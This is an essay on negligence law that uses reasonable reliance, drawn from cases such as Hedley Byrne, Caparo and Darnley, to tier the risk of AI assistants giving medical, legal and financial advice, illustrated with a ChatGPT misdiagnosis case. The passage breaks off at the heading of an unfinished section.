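# Reasonable reliance as a basis for tiering the risk of AI advice

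## Why the law asks whether advice could be relied on

In law, reliance means acting, or refraining from acting, because of what somebody said. Courts in England, North America and other common-law jurisdictions use it to decide when a person who gives careless advice must pay for the resulting harm. Their usual standard is reasonable reliance, which means that a sensible person in the same position would also have relied on the statement. Judges developed this standard in disputes over advice from bankers, accountants and surveyors. AI assistants now answer questions on the same subjects and many others. This raises the problem of who should pay when somebody acts on a wrong answer, and of whether lawmakers could use reliance in advance to decide which assistants should carry heavier obligations.

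A case from a Swiss hospital illustrates the first problem. *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes a 63-year-old man who began to see double after a procedure for an irregular heartbeat. The specialist who had done the procedure called the symptom a harmless after-effect and told him to see a doctor or go to the emergency department if it came back. When it did, the man asked ChatGPT whether visual disturbance was possible after such a procedure. ChatGPT answered yes, listed some mild causes, advised him to inform his doctor, and added that the problem usually passes by itself within a short time. He stayed at home until a third episode about 24 hours later, when he called an ambulance. The hospital diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, or mini-stroke, in which the blood supply to part of the brain fails briefly.

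He went home two days later with no lasting damage. Suppose instead that the lost day had left him unable to use his left hand. Should OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, be held responsible?

Several facts count against him. His doctor had told him to seek help if the symptom returned, he already suspected a stroke, and he was hoping for a milder explanation that would save him the trip. The chatbot's answer also advised him to tell his doctor. But he found the doctors' explanation partly incomprehensible, while he considered the chatbot's answer a "valuable, precise and understandable risk assessment". The reassurance also depended on how he had worded the question. When Saenger and colleagues asked ChatGPT directly whether the symptom could be a stroke, the answer urged the user not to delay seeking care. A patient can hardly know which question to ask. The model, ChatGPT 3.5, has long been superseded,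 and a current assistant might well do better with the same question, but the legal problem would be the same for any assistant that got it wrong.

### What the injured person has to prove

Such a claim falls under the law of negligence, which lets a person harmed by somebody else's carelessness claim compensation. The claimant has to prove four things. First, the defendant owed them a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to cause another person a given kind of harm. Second, the defendant breached that duty by falling below the standard of a reasonable person in that role. Third, the breach caused the harm (causation). Fourth, the claimant suffered a kind of loss for which the law gives compensation.

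The closest parallel with a human speaker is the UK Supreme Court's *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018). In May 2010 an attacker struck Michael Darnley on the head. He went to a hospital emergency department, where the receptionist told him he would have to wait up to four or five hours. In fact a triage nurse, who decides which patients are most urgent, would have seen him within 30 minutes. Darnley felt too ill to wait and left after 19 minutes. Within an hour of leaving he collapsed from bleeding inside the skull, and he now has permanent brain damage and severe paralysis on his left side.

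Darnley lost at trial and in the Court of Appeal, but won in the Supreme Court. The judges applied the established duty of a hospital that runs an emergency department to take reasonable care not to cause physical injury to the people who come to it, including by giving them misleading information. The receptionist's lack of medical training did not affect this duty, because the hospital had chosen to make her the first point of contact. The court did consider her role when deciding breach, and measured her against an averagely competent and well-informed receptionist, who could not be expected to predict waiting times to the minute but would have known the usual procedure for head injuries. The trial judge's findings established causation, because Darnley would have stayed if he had known about the 30 minutes, and surgery would then have come early enough for a near-full recovery.

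In the unlucky version of his story, the man with double vision would have a clear loss. To prove causation, he would need evidence that a different answer would have sent him to hospital and that the lost hours mattered. Breach would depend on what a competent provider of such a system would have done about questions like his. Duty looks like the hardest element to prove. Nobody at OpenAI had accepted him as a patient, so he could not simply assume that the company owed him the same duty as the hospital. Jasper Wong writes in *Counsel*, a magazine for barristers, that the point is open in English law. He thinks existing principles favour a duty on chatbot providers, at least where they market the product as an intelligent assistant, but the only decision he identifies directly on the point comes from a Canadian tribunal.

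### Injury to the body and loss of money

In *Darnley* the UK Supreme Court noted that the claim was for physical injury "and not economic loss". This distinction matters throughout the law of negligence. Purely financial loss, or pure economic loss, is money lost without any damage to the claimant's body or property. If a contractor carelessly cuts the power cable to a factory and ruins a batch of metal in the furnace, the owner has suffered property damage. If the cut only stops production for a day, the owner has lost only profit, and English courts have generally refused to make the contractor pay for it. In an Irish dispute over roadworks, extracted in legalguide.ie's *Economic Loss*, the defendants likewise asked the court to dismiss a claim because it was for economic loss alone.

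Bad advice often causes only financial loss, as when someone buys the wrong shares or misses a filing deadline. Until 1963, English law gave such a person little help outside contract and fraud. That year, in *Hedley Byrne v Heller*, the House of Lords, then the highest UK court, accepted that a careless statement could create a duty of care even where the only loss was money. In *Negligent Misrepresentation*, Fridman (1976) counted the decision as the latest great change in the law of torts, the civil wrongs that include negligence. The resulting claim is called negligent misstatement, or negligent misrepresentation in North America.

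Reliance matters more to whether a duty exists when the harm is financial than when it is physical. When a hospital misinforms a patient, the duty comes from their relationship, and the patient's reliance later helps prove that the misinformation caused the injury. When a stranger gives a bad financial tip, there may be no relationship apart from the tip itself. Whether a duty existed then depends largely on whether the listener was entitled to rely on the tip and whether the speaker should have expected that reliance. The legal analysis of a wrong answer about chest pain therefore starts differently from that of a wrong answer about a tax deadline, even when the same assistant gives both.

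### Why courts are warier of words than of acts

Courts ask whether advice could be relied on partly because words can spread so widely. A careless driver endangers the people on one stretch of road, whereas careless advice can reach people the speaker has never heard of, who then use it for purposes the speaker never considered. If all of them could sue, one slip might cost far more than the speaker could ever have earned from the advice. Auditors are the standard example. Many people may read a company's audited accounts and rely on them when buying its shares, yet, as Wong notes, auditors owe no duty of care in negligence to potential buyers of the company.

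It is unclear how this argument applies to chatbots. An answer written for one user about that user's symptoms is more like a consultation than a publication, and the provider knows that a particular person will read it. But the same system produces an enormous number of these answers, and a single flaw can repeat across many conversations, so the total exposure is very large even though each user is identifiable.

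The other main reason for caution is that a person who hears bad advice, unlike a pedestrian hit by a car, still chooses whether to act on it. This argument defeated Darnley in the lower courts. The trial judge held that the decision to leave was ultimately his own, and two of the three appeal judges agreed that he should accept responsibility for it. The UK Supreme Court disagreed, because the misleading information had helped to produce his decision and it was foreseeable that a patient facing a wait of several hours might go home. So the listener's choice does not automatically defeat a claim, but it does make the surrounding facts important. The man with double vision would find it harder to win than Darnley did, because he had a doctor's instruction to the contrary.

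Judges also worry that liability will make people stop giving information. In *Darnley* the appeal judges feared that hospitals would tell receptionists to say nothing beyond asking for patients' details. The Supreme Court thought this danger considerably overstated, since claimants would still have to prove carelessness and causation. The worry deserves some weight with chatbots, because refusing to answer can also injure people. The case report *Overcoming Normalcy Bias in Acute Myocardial Infarction* describes a man in his early sixties who, in August 2025, mistook the signs of a heart attack for toothache and tiredness. He typed his symptoms into a commercial AI system, and the answer prompted him to seek emergency care. A provider that refused all questions about symptoms would have avoided the Swiss case, but it would not have prompted this man to seek care.

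### Who stands behind a chatbot

Darnley had one hospital to sue, but an AI assistant often has two or more companies behind it. The developer builds a model or an application, and the deployer offers it to users. OpenAI is both when somebody uses ChatGPT. When an airline puts a chatbot on its website, the airline is the deployer, even if another company built the software. The Canadian decision that Wong cites, *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), concerned such a chatbot. The tribunal held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a static page or the chatbot, and awarded the customer about 650 Canadian dollars.

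The division matters most for general-purpose models, which developers build for many uses. The developer may have little idea whether a given customer will turn the model into a homework helper or a symptom checker. The deployer chooses the use and usually writes the promises that users read. But the developer controls how the model behaves, and a small deployer may be unable to find a dangerous flaw in it. Any scheme of obligations has to decide which ones fall on the developer and which on the deployer.

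### Sorting systems before anyone is hurt

A negligence claim comes after the injury and settles one dispute. Few such claims may ever reach a court because, as Wong points out, it is hard to see how suing OpenAI over a misstatement would be worthwhile for an individual. Yet *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of US adults used chatbots for at least one health purpose in June 2026. A quarter of adults used them to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15% used them to help decide whether to go to a doctor, the decision that went wrong in the Swiss case.

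People who need legal or financial help commonly use AI. About one in six people in the UK with a recent legal dispute (233 out of 1,428) had used a chatbot to discuss it, according to *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026), a study by the law reform charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab. In the US, a Gallup survey reported by Morga (2026) found that about one in five people who had sought financial advice in the past year had turned to AI.

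These figures show how many people ask AI for advice, but not how many act on an answer without checking it. Polls by the health research organisation KFF come a little closer. In a February and March poll (KFF, 2026), 58% of those who had used AI for advice about their physical health said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider, which leaves roughly four in ten who did not. Some of them presumably had no need to. But about a fifth of AI health users gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason for using AI, and in a separate poll in May (KFF, 2026), 44% of adults had little or no confidence that they could tell true from false health information from a chatbot.

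Tiering sorts AI systems into classes before an injury happens and attaches heavier obligations to some classes than to others, much as many countries let shops sell mild painkillers freely but require a prescription for stronger drugs. The obligations might include testing before release, warnings, record-keeping or insurance. UK finance already has a simple version. According to *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, a notice from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), general-purpose chatbots fall outside regulation, while tools set up specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within the FCA's remit.

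There are four main ways to draw the line between tiers. A reliance line puts heavier obligations on an assistant the more reason its users have to act on its answers without checking them. General information sits in the lowest tier, and advice to people who cannot check it sits in the highest. A capability line depends on what a model can do, or on a stand-in such as the computing power used to train it. A licensed-activity line applies when an assistant does work that a human would need a licence to do, such as practising medicine or law. A product-defect line treats the assistant as a manufactured product and depends on whether its design is unsafe, regardless of whether anyone was entitled to trust its output.

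These lines can put the same assistant in different classes. A modest model that a clinic offers its patients for medical advice might rank high on reliance and low on capability, while a very powerful model sold only to programmers might rank the other way round. The way to compare the lines is to apply them to assistants whose mistakes can harm people's health or make them lose legal rights or savings, and then to agents, which are AI systems that file, buy or send things for a user as well as answering questions. A workable line has to let a company know before release which class its product falls into. It also has to put the heavier obligations where serious harm is likely, which courts have never had to do when deciding reliance one case at a time, after the event.

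## How courts decide whether reliance on advice was justified

Courts developed their rules on reliance mostly in disputes between businesses, and the oldest of the leading cases concerns a shipment of beans. In 1918 Glanzer Brothers agreed to buy 905 bags, priced by their certified weight. The seller hired public weighers, told them Glanzer was the buyer, and asked them to give Glanzer a copy of the certificate. The weighers certified 228,380 pounds. Glanzer paid on that basis, tried to resell the beans, and found that the true weight was 11,854 pounds lower. It sued the weighers for the $1,261.26 it had overpaid.

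In *Glanzer v. Shepard* (1922), New York's highest court held that weighers owed a duty of care to the buyers of the goods they weighed as well as to the seller who paid them. A lower court had held that the buyers could not sue because they had no contract with the weighers. Judge Benjamin Cardozo reasoned that the weighers presented themselves to the public as skilled, knew that the buyers would pay based on the weight certificate, and sent a copy for that purpose. He called the buyers' use of the certificate "the end and aim of the transaction". He contrasted such a certificate with a casual answer given out of courtesy, where the listener may have to bear the risk of a mistake.

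Nine years later the same court had to decide how far this duty extended. In January 1924 a rubber importer, Fred Stern & Co., hired the accountants Touche, Niven & Co. to certify its balance sheet. The accountants knew that Stern would show it to banks and other lenders, and they supplied 32 numbered copies, but nobody told them who would see the copies or which loans they would be used for. The balance sheet showed a net worth of about $1.07 million, but the company was insolvent, and one of its employees had added more than $700,000 of fictitious sales to the books. A finance company called Ultramares lent Stern money after seeing one of the copies and lost it when Stern went bankrupt a year later. A jury awarded Ultramares $187,576.32.

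In *Ultramares Corporation v. Touche*, Cardozo (1931) agreed that the evidence supported a finding of careless auditing, but the court rejected the negligence claim. The accountants had done the work for Stern's benefit, and a duty to everyone who might see it would have exposed them to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The court ordered a new trial on a separate fraud claim, which the law lets a wider group of people bring.

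The accountants could foresee that lenders would rely on their work, but unlike the weighers, they did not know of a particular lender or deal. When the loss is purely financial, courts have usually required more than foreseeable reliance to impose liability.

### Undertaking to answer for a statement

English law reached a similar position in *Hedley Byrne v Heller*. Hedley Byrne was an advertising agency that had placed orders for a client on terms that made the agency liable for the cost. It had its bank ask the client's bank, Heller & Partners, whether the client was financially sound. Heller gave favourable references but stated that they were "without responsibility". The client then failed to pay, and the agency lost £17,000.

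The House of Lords assumed that Heller had been careless, and held that it would have owed the agency a duty of care if it had not added those words. The judges had to explain why a bank should be liable for a free statement to someone who was not its customer. Lord Devlin's explanation, which *Banker's Liability for Negligent Reference* reproduces, was that the bank's responsibility is "voluntarily accepted or undertaken". Lawyers now call this an assumption of responsibility. The test is objective, so a court looks at what the speaker said and did, and does not need evidence that the speaker privately intended to be liable.

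Lord Reid said that such a speaker, on receiving a serious inquiry, can decline to answer, can answer while making clear that they accept no responsibility or have not made the inquiries a careful answer would need, or can simply answer and so accept some responsibility for taking care. Heller answered but disclaimed responsibility. According to *Absence of Negligence in Hedley Byrne v Heller*, the inquirer had asked for a reference on those terms, so the disclaimer was expected.

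In the later UK Supreme Court case *Steel and another v NRAM Limited*, Lord Wilson (2018) treated reasonable reliance as central to *Hedley Byrne*. Once the bank had disclaimed responsibility, the agency could not reasonably rely on what it said. Wilson also distinguished two requirements. It must have been reasonable for the listener to rely on the statement, and the speaker should reasonably have foreseen that the listener would do so. Usually both are met or neither is, but there can be exceptions. An AI company with good data on its users may know that many of them follow its answers without checking, even when a judge would think this unreasonable. Those users would meet the foreseeability requirement, but their claims would still fail.

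### The purpose of a statement

The facts of *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (House of Lords, 1990) resemble those of *Ultramares*, except that the claimant was also a shareholder in the audited company. Caparo began buying shares in Fidelity, an electrical equipment maker, in June 1984, after disappointing results had cut the share price from 143p to 63p. It bought more after Fidelity sent the audited accounts to shareholders, and by late October it owned 91.8% of the company. Caparo then alleged that the accounts showed a profit of about £1.3 million when they should have shown a loss of more than £400,000. It argued that the auditors should have seen that Fidelity was a likely takeover target and that a bidder might rely on the accounts.

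The House of Lords held that, even if all this was true, the auditors owed Caparo no duty of care, either as an outside investor or as a shareholder buying more shares. Parliament required the audit so that shareholders could exercise their rights together at the company's general meetings, not to help anyone decide whether to buy shares. So a person can receive a statement directly from the right source and still have no claim if they use it for something other than its purpose.

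Lord Bridge found that in the earlier cases claimants had won, the adviser knew what transaction the claimant was considering, that the advice would reach them, and that they would very probably rely on it in deciding whether to go ahead. He thought the position entirely different when a statement goes into general circulation and strangers use it for purposes its maker had no particular reason to expect. He was concerned partly about the size of the liability, as in *Ultramares*. He also thought it unfair to let anyone use an expert's knowledge and then hold the expert responsible for the result.

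In *Caparo*, Lord Bridge wanted judges to develop the duty of care in small steps from situations already decided. Wilson explains that lawyers long misread the case as laying down a general test that required foreseeable harm, a close enough relationship, and fairness. Lord Bridge thought the last two ideas were too vague to serve as practical tests. Under his approach, an English judge with a chatbot case would look for the closest human comparison, which is hard to find because a chatbot's advice resembles both a consultation and a publication.

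### When the listener should have checked

The claimant in *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1990) was an ordinary person buying a modest house in Norwich, whereas Hedley Byrne and Caparo were businesses that could look after themselves. Mrs Smith applied to a building society for a loan and paid it a fee for a valuation. The society instructed a firm of surveyors, whose report said that the house needed no essential repairs. She saw the report and bought the house without commissioning her own survey. The surveyor had failed to notice that the removal of the chimney breasts had left the chimneys without proper support, and they later collapsed. Her application form and the report both contained disclaimers of liability.

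The buyer won. The surveyors were working for the lender, but they knew that she would see their report and would probably rely on it, and she had paid for it. The House of Lords heard a second appeal, *Harris v Wyre Forest District Council*, at the same time. Those buyers also won, although the lender never showed them the valuation. As the House of Lords recalled in *Caparo*, they had rightly inferred from the offer of a loan that a professional thought the house worth at least the amount of the loan. The buyers in both cases could have paid for their own survey, but this did not matter because surveyors knew that most people buying houses of that kind did not do so.

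In *Steel v NRAM*, Jane Steel was a Glasgow solicitor acting for a company whose business-park units secured a loan from the bank Northern Rock. The bank had agreed to release one unit in return for £495,000 and keep its security over two others. At five o'clock the evening before the sale, Steel emailed the bank that the whole loan was being paid off, and attached documents giving up its security over all three units. This was wrong, and she could never explain why she had written it. The manager with authority to approve the request passed it on for action one minute after it reached him, without checking the file, and the bank signed the documents that morning. The mistake eventually cost the bank almost £370,000.

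The UK Supreme Court held unanimously that Steel owed the bank no duty. The bank had proposed the terms of the deal and could have checked them in its own file within moments. Lord Wilson could find no case in which a speaker had assumed responsibility for a careless statement about a fact wholly within the listener's knowledge. The court also gave weight to Steel's role as the other side's solicitor, on whom a party would not normally rely.

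Both claimants could have discovered the truth before acting. The bank needed only to open a file that its staff understood. Mrs Smith would have had to find and pay a second surveyor for information she believed she had just paid the first one to provide. An appeal judge in *James McNaughton v Hicks Anderson* (1991), which Wilson quotes, framed the general issue as a series of questions, including whether the listener should have used their own judgment or sought independent advice. The judge added that a business dealing at arm's length may find it hard to show that it was entitled to do neither.

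Judges can disagree about whether reliance was reasonable. The trial judge in *Steel* found for the solicitor, the appeal court found for the bank by two to one, and all five Supreme Court judges found for the solicitor. Wilson described the reasonableness of reliance as an evaluation, which is not clearly a question of fact or of law. Classifying products by reasonable reliance before launch could produce similar disagreement, although a regulator would be judging how typical users behave rather than what one bank manager did on one morning.

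### American rules for lost money and for injury

Each US state has its own negligence law, but many state courts borrow from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of case law written by the judges, lawyers and academics of the American Law Institute. The *Restatement* covers carelessly given information in two places.

Section 552 is about financial loss. The claimant has to show that:

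- the defendant supplied false information in the course of a business, profession or job, or in some other transaction in which it had a financial interest;
- the information was for the guidance of others in their business transactions;
- the defendant failed to take reasonable care in obtaining or communicating it;
- the claimant lost money through justifiable reliance on it.

The section then restricts who can sue, following the distinction between *Glanzer* and *Ultramares*. The claimant normally has to belong to a limited group that the defendant meant to guide, or knew its client meant to guide. They must also have relied on the information in the transaction the defendant had in mind, or in a substantially similar one.

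Under section 311, a person who negligently gives false information is liable for physical harm that results when someone acts in reasonable reliance on it. The rule applies even if the speaker is not in business and the listener does not belong to a limited group. It also covers third parties whom the speaker should expect the listener's action to endanger. If a doctor carelessly tells a family that a patient is not infectious, and they invite a neighbour in, the neighbour may have a claim if infected. Courts have not applied the section as broadly as its wording might allow. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to hold a book publisher responsible for the accuracy of its author's text.

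In practice, the two sections differ more in who can sue whom than in how careful the listener must be. The rule about financial loss requires "justifiable" reliance, while the rule about injury requires "reasonable" reliance. This seems backwards if read literally, because "justifiable" is often the more lenient word. But a neighbouring provision, section 552A, largely removes the difference by barring a claim for financial loss from anyone who was negligent in relying on the information.

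In fraud cases, however, the choice of word can decide the outcome. The US Supreme Court explained why in *Field v. Mans* (1995). The Fields had sold land to a company controlled by Philip Mans, who personally guaranteed the unpaid part of the price. The company needed the Fields' consent before transferring the land. Mans had it transferred without their consent, then wrote asking them to waive that right without mentioning the transfer. After he went bankrupt, the Fields argued that his debt to them should survive the bankruptcy because he had deceived them. The lower courts ruled against them, finding their reliance unreasonable because a search of the public land records would have revealed the transfer.

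The Supreme Court held that this was the wrong test. Bankruptcy law required only justifiable reliance, which depends on the person's own knowledge and abilities and generally involves no duty to investigate unless something has put them on notice. The Court used two examples from the *Restatement*. If a seller says that land is free of mortgages, the buyer can rely on that even if the land registry is across the street. But a buyer who is told that a horse is sound cannot complain that it has only one eye if a glance would have shown it. The test can also be strict, since an expert is not justified in believing something they should have recognized as false from their own knowledge.

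Courts are this lenient largely because the speaker lied, and a liar can hardly complain that the victim should have been more careful. Most claims over AI advice will presumably allege that the adviser was careless, so reasonable reliance is the more relevant standard. It also allows for differences between people, because courts consider what a sensible person would have done in the same position, and a first-time house buyer's position differs from a bank's.

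### The facts that recur

Seven considerations recur in these courts' reasons, though none of the courts worked through a checklist. The table lists each consideration with the case in which it most influenced the result.

| Consideration | Reliance looks more reasonable when | Case that best shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Professed skill | the speaker claims expertise in the subject | *Glanzer*: professional weighers certified a weight |
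| Knowledge of the user's purpose | the speaker knows what the listener is deciding | *Caparo*: the audit was for shareholders' meetings, and the claimant used it to buy shares |
| Personalisation | the statement is for one person or a small, known group | *Ultramares*: the accountants supplied 32 copies for unnamed readers |
| Ease and cost of checking | checking would be slow, expensive or beyond the listener | *Steel*: the bank had the terms in its own file |
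| Disparity of knowledge | the speaker knows far more than the listener | *Smith*: a surveyor advised an ordinary buyer |
| Stakes | a mistake would be serious and the listener has no practical alternative | *Smith*: the buyer was committing herself to a home |
| Warnings | the speaker gives no clear warning | *Hedley Byrne*: the bank answered "without responsibility" |

Courts do not simply add up these considerations. In *Steel*, most of them supported the bank. The solicitor knew exactly which transaction was under way, wrote to two named employees, and attached no disclaimer. But the bank could easily have checked her statement, and this outweighed the rest, especially since the bank knew more about its own loan than she did. Giving each factor a fixed weight would probably have led to the wrong result in *Steel*.

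The table omits payment because courts treat it mainly as evidence of other factors. Heller charged the advertising agency nothing, and in *Togstad v. Vesely* (1980) a Minnesota court held a law firm liable for an opinion it had not billed for. Still, a fee makes it harder for the speaker to claim that the answer was only a courtesy.

Stakes are the most awkward of the seven factors, and none of these cases was decided on them alone. If a mistake would be disastrous, the speaker has more reason to take care, but the listener also has more reason to check. In *Smith*, the size of the purchase, relative to what such a buyer could afford to lose, supported a duty. But Lord Griffiths left open what should happen with commercial property or very expensive houses, where it may be reasonable to expect buyers to pay for their own survey. High stakes therefore seem to strengthen a claim mainly where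 the listener cannot realistically check.

Peter Wills points out in *Care for Chatbots* that the law assumes someone who responds to another person knows something about them. But a user can now describe their whole situation to a language model and receive a tailored reply without anyone at the company learning of it. Wills proposes redefining knowledge so that a duty can still arise when a model gives individualised advice. Some change of this kind seems necessary, because otherwise a company could truthfully say it didn't know any user's purpose, and it would be no more responsible for the model's most personal answers than for a general article. US investment law already distinguishes personal from impersonal advice, following *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), but the courts had human advisers in mind there too.

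English lawyers expect judges to apply these ideas to AI rather than replace them. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, consulted on a draft about AI harms in January 2026. *UKJT consultation*, a summary of the draft by the law firm CMS, reports that claims over false AI statements will probably depend on whether a legal person assumed responsibility and whether reliance was reasonable in the context.

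### When a disclaimer works

The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 limits how far a business can avoid liability for its advice with a disclaimer like the one in *Hedley Byrne*. A business cannot use a contract term or a notice to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. It can exclude liability for other loss, including purely financial loss, only if the exclusion is reasonable. For a notice that is not part of a contract, the court asks whether, in all the circumstances, it would be fair and reasonable to let the business rely on it.

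The surveyors in *Smith* argued that the Act did not apply to their disclaimer. They said that the disclaimer, like Heller's, had prevented a duty of care from arising, so there was no liability to exclude. The House of Lords rejected this argument. A court first asks whether there would have been a duty without the disclaimer, and only then whether the disclaimer is reasonable.

Lord Griffiths suggested four matters to consider at the second stage: whether the parties had equal bargaining power, whether the claimant could practicably have got advice elsewhere, given the cost and time, how difficult the task was, and which side could better bear the loss. All four counted against the surveyors. Mrs Smith had no power to object to the disclaimer, and a second survey would have strained the budget of a buyer like her. The inspection was not especially difficult, and surveyors carry insurance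 against such claims.

Since 2015 the Consumer Rights Act has governed notices from businesses to consumers. It keeps the ban on excluding liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence, and unfair notices of any other kind do not bind consumers. Disclaimers like Heller's therefore still work best between businesses with similar bargaining power. Neither Act applies to disclaimers by a private person giving an opinion outside business.

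So an English court would not let an AI company defeat a personal-injury claim merely by citing a term that excludes its liability. The company could still argue that a warning had made the user's reliance unreasonable, but that argument would depend heavily on the warning's content. A man with double vision learns nothing about his symptom from a notice that the company accepts no responsibility for medical information. A message that double vision can indicate a stroke, and that he should go to hospital now, gives him a reason to act differently. If he stays at home after reading it, the difficulty for his claim is that he did not follow the advice he received. A general reminder that the assistant can make mistakes falls between the two, and users may learn little from it because they see it under every answer, right or wrong.

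Wong compares chatbots to human advisers. He writes that it would be odd if a person who gave detailed legal or medical advice for a fee could eliminate their duty with a general disclaimer, and equally odd to hold a company to whatever a user can trick its chatbot into writing. He expects courts to avoid both extremes and consider everything the provider has represented about the product, including in its marketing.

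The Taskforce's final statement, published in July 2026, suggests that labels can matter more for somebody who only passes an answer on. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* summarises the Taskforce's view that a person who forwards information as AI output, with no knowledge or belief about it, probably has no responsibility for its accuracy. A business that presents a chatbot as speaking on its behalf is in a weaker position, as Air Canada was in *Moffatt*. The developer of a general-purpose assistant labels every answer as AI output but also invites the questions. The label alone should not decide the developer's case, because everything else it tells users about the assistant affects how far they can sensibly trust it.

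A warning can also reduce the damages without defeating the claim. English courts can lower damages for contributory negligence, which means that claimants were partly to blame for their own harm. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) gives the Taskforce's example of a driver who follows an AI-planned route despite knowing that it has serious hazards another route would avoid. The driver would probably receive less, but not necessarily nothing. According to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), the Taskforce thinks courts are less likely to find contributory negligence by a private user than by a commercial one. The Taskforce's statement does not bind the courts, though judges may well find it persuasive.

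### The double-vision example with two human advisers

The case of the Swiss patient with double vision shows how these considerations can lead to different conclusions about the same words. Suppose again that the lost day left him with permanent damage, but that he had asked his question on a patients' forum. A stranger using a nickname had replied much as ChatGPT did, saying that this can happen after the procedure, that it usually passes soon, and that he should tell his doctor.

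The stranger knew why the patient was asking and replied to him personally, which helps the patient's claim. The other considerations count against it. The stranger claimed no medical skill, and his reply was the casual sort of answer that Cardozo distinguished from a certificate. The patient had no reason to think that the stranger knew more than he did, and could have telephoned the hospital to check. With so much at stake, a sensible person would have followed the specialist's instruction to seek care if the symptom returned. The stranger needed no disclaimer, because the setting made it clear enough that his answer was casual. In a US state that follows section 311, the claim would fail because the reliance was unreasonable. The fact that the stranger was unpaid and not in the business of giving medical information would not be enough to defeat it.

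If the stranger had falsely claimed to be a neurologist, the case would be closer, because the patient would have had some reason to believe that the stranger knew more than he did. But the patient could not have confirmed the claim, and he would still have had the specialist's instruction, so he might well lose anyway.

Now suppose he paid for a video consultation and a doctor spoke the same words. The doctor professes skill, knows what the patient is trying to decide, and is answering him alone. The patient cannot check the answer without finding another doctor, and he paid because the doctor knows more than he does. The specialist's instruction to see a doctor now helps his case, because he followed it. The advice to tell his doctor no longer serves as a warning. If the clinic's booking page excluded liability for injury caused by negligence, English law would disregard that term.

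His reliance would therefore be reasonable. The duty of care would hardly be in dispute, since doctors owe one to their patients regardless of reliance, but he would still have to prove breach and causation.

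## Which duties follow once reliance is justified

Once a court finds that the patient was entitled to rely on the video doctor, it still has to decide whether the doctor did anything wrong. A duty of care requires an adviser to be careful, and careful advisers sometimes make mistakes, so the court has to decide how a careful adviser in that role would have behaved. It also has to decide which of the patient's losses the doctor should pay for.

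### The standard of care

An adviser has to be as careful as an ordinary sensible person, unless he professes a special skill, in which case he has to match people who have it. In *Phillips v William Whiteley* (1938), a woman developed an abscess after a jeweller's employee pierced her ears. The judge held him to the standard of a careful jeweller and rejected her claim, because a customer who wants a surgeon's precautions should go to a surgeon.

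English courts usually judge doctors by the test in *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). A doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of other doctors would have acted the same way, even if some colleagues disagree. Since *Bolitho* (1997), judges can reject professional opinion that has no logical basis. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) concludes that *Bolam* still applies when clinicians use AI.

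According to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026), the Taskforce thinks professionals could be negligent if they fail to check that an AI system suits the task, or fail to supervise it. It thinks they could also be negligent for not using AI, and gives the example of a radiologist who does without an affordable system that is highly effective at finding tumours. A hospital cannot pass on its duty to treat patients safely. As Mishcon de Reya explain, it is therefore likely to be liable for harm from an AI tool even if it was not careless in allowing staff to use it, though it may be able to recover some of what it pays from the developer.

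The standard is less clear for a company whose assistant answers the public directly. Slaughter and May report the Taskforce's suggestion that courts should look for carelessness in design, testing and deployment rather than in the false statement itself. If courts took that approach, a doctor and a chatbot could give a patient the same wrong answer with different legal results. For the doctor, a court would ask whether a competent doctor could have given that answer. The chatbot's company might escape liability by showing that it had tested the system sensibly and that the error was hard to find. A company that advertised its product as equal to a doctor would be in a weaker position, since it would have claimed a doctor's skill.

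### Asking, warning, referring and correcting

A careful adviser often has to do more than answer the question. In the UK Supreme Court case *BPE Solicitors and another v Hughes-Holland* (2017), Richard Gabriel, a semi-retired businessman, had agreed to lend a builder friend £200,000. He believed the money would pay for converting a disused heating tower into offices. The builder actually planned to spend most of it on moving the tower from one of his companies to another, which would clear a £150,000 bank debt. Gabriel's solicitor took instructions from a voicemail the builder had left, never confirmed them with Gabriel, and reused an old document which stated that the loan would help pay for development.

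Gabriel misunderstood where the money was going, and a phone call would probably have exposed the mistake. The trial judge held that the solicitor had no duty to advise on whether the project was a good investment, but should have warned Gabriel where the money was going. So an adviser may have to volunteer a fact that the client has not asked about, if it bears on the work the adviser has taken on.

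Doctors have a stricter duty to warn. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must tell patients about any treatment risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would think significant. A doctor who doesn't mention such a risk cannot defend the omission merely by showing that other doctors wouldn't have mentioned it either.

Sometimes the careful course is to refer the person to someone else. In 2006 a Ms Meadows asked her GP practice whether she carried the gene for haemophilia, a disorder that prevents blood from clotting properly. The practice arranged blood tests, and Dr Khan told her the results were normal. Hailsham Chambers' *Khan (Respondent) v Meadows (Appellant)* explains that the tests showed only that she did not have haemophilia herself. To find out whether she carried the gene, she needed a referral for genetic testing.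 She later gave birth to a son with the condition.

An adviser may also have to correct something they said earlier. In *With v O'Flanagan* (1936), a doctor selling his practice truthfully told a buyer that it earned £2,000 a year. He then fell ill, and by the time they signed the contract four months later, the practice was earning almost nothing. The Court of Appeal held that he should have told the buyer about the change. However, a professional who has finished a job does not normally have to keep old advice under review.

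All four duties are hard to apply to a chatbot. A doctor who heard about the Swiss patient's double vision would probably have asked about weakness or trouble speaking before reassuring him. An assistant can be designed to ask the same questions and to tell users to call an ambulance when their answers suggest a stroke. Correction is harder, because even if a company fixes a dangerous error in its model, people who already received the wrong answer will not know unless the company tells them. The company may have records that would let it find them, but reading through health conversations would raise privacy problems.

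### Which losses the duty covers

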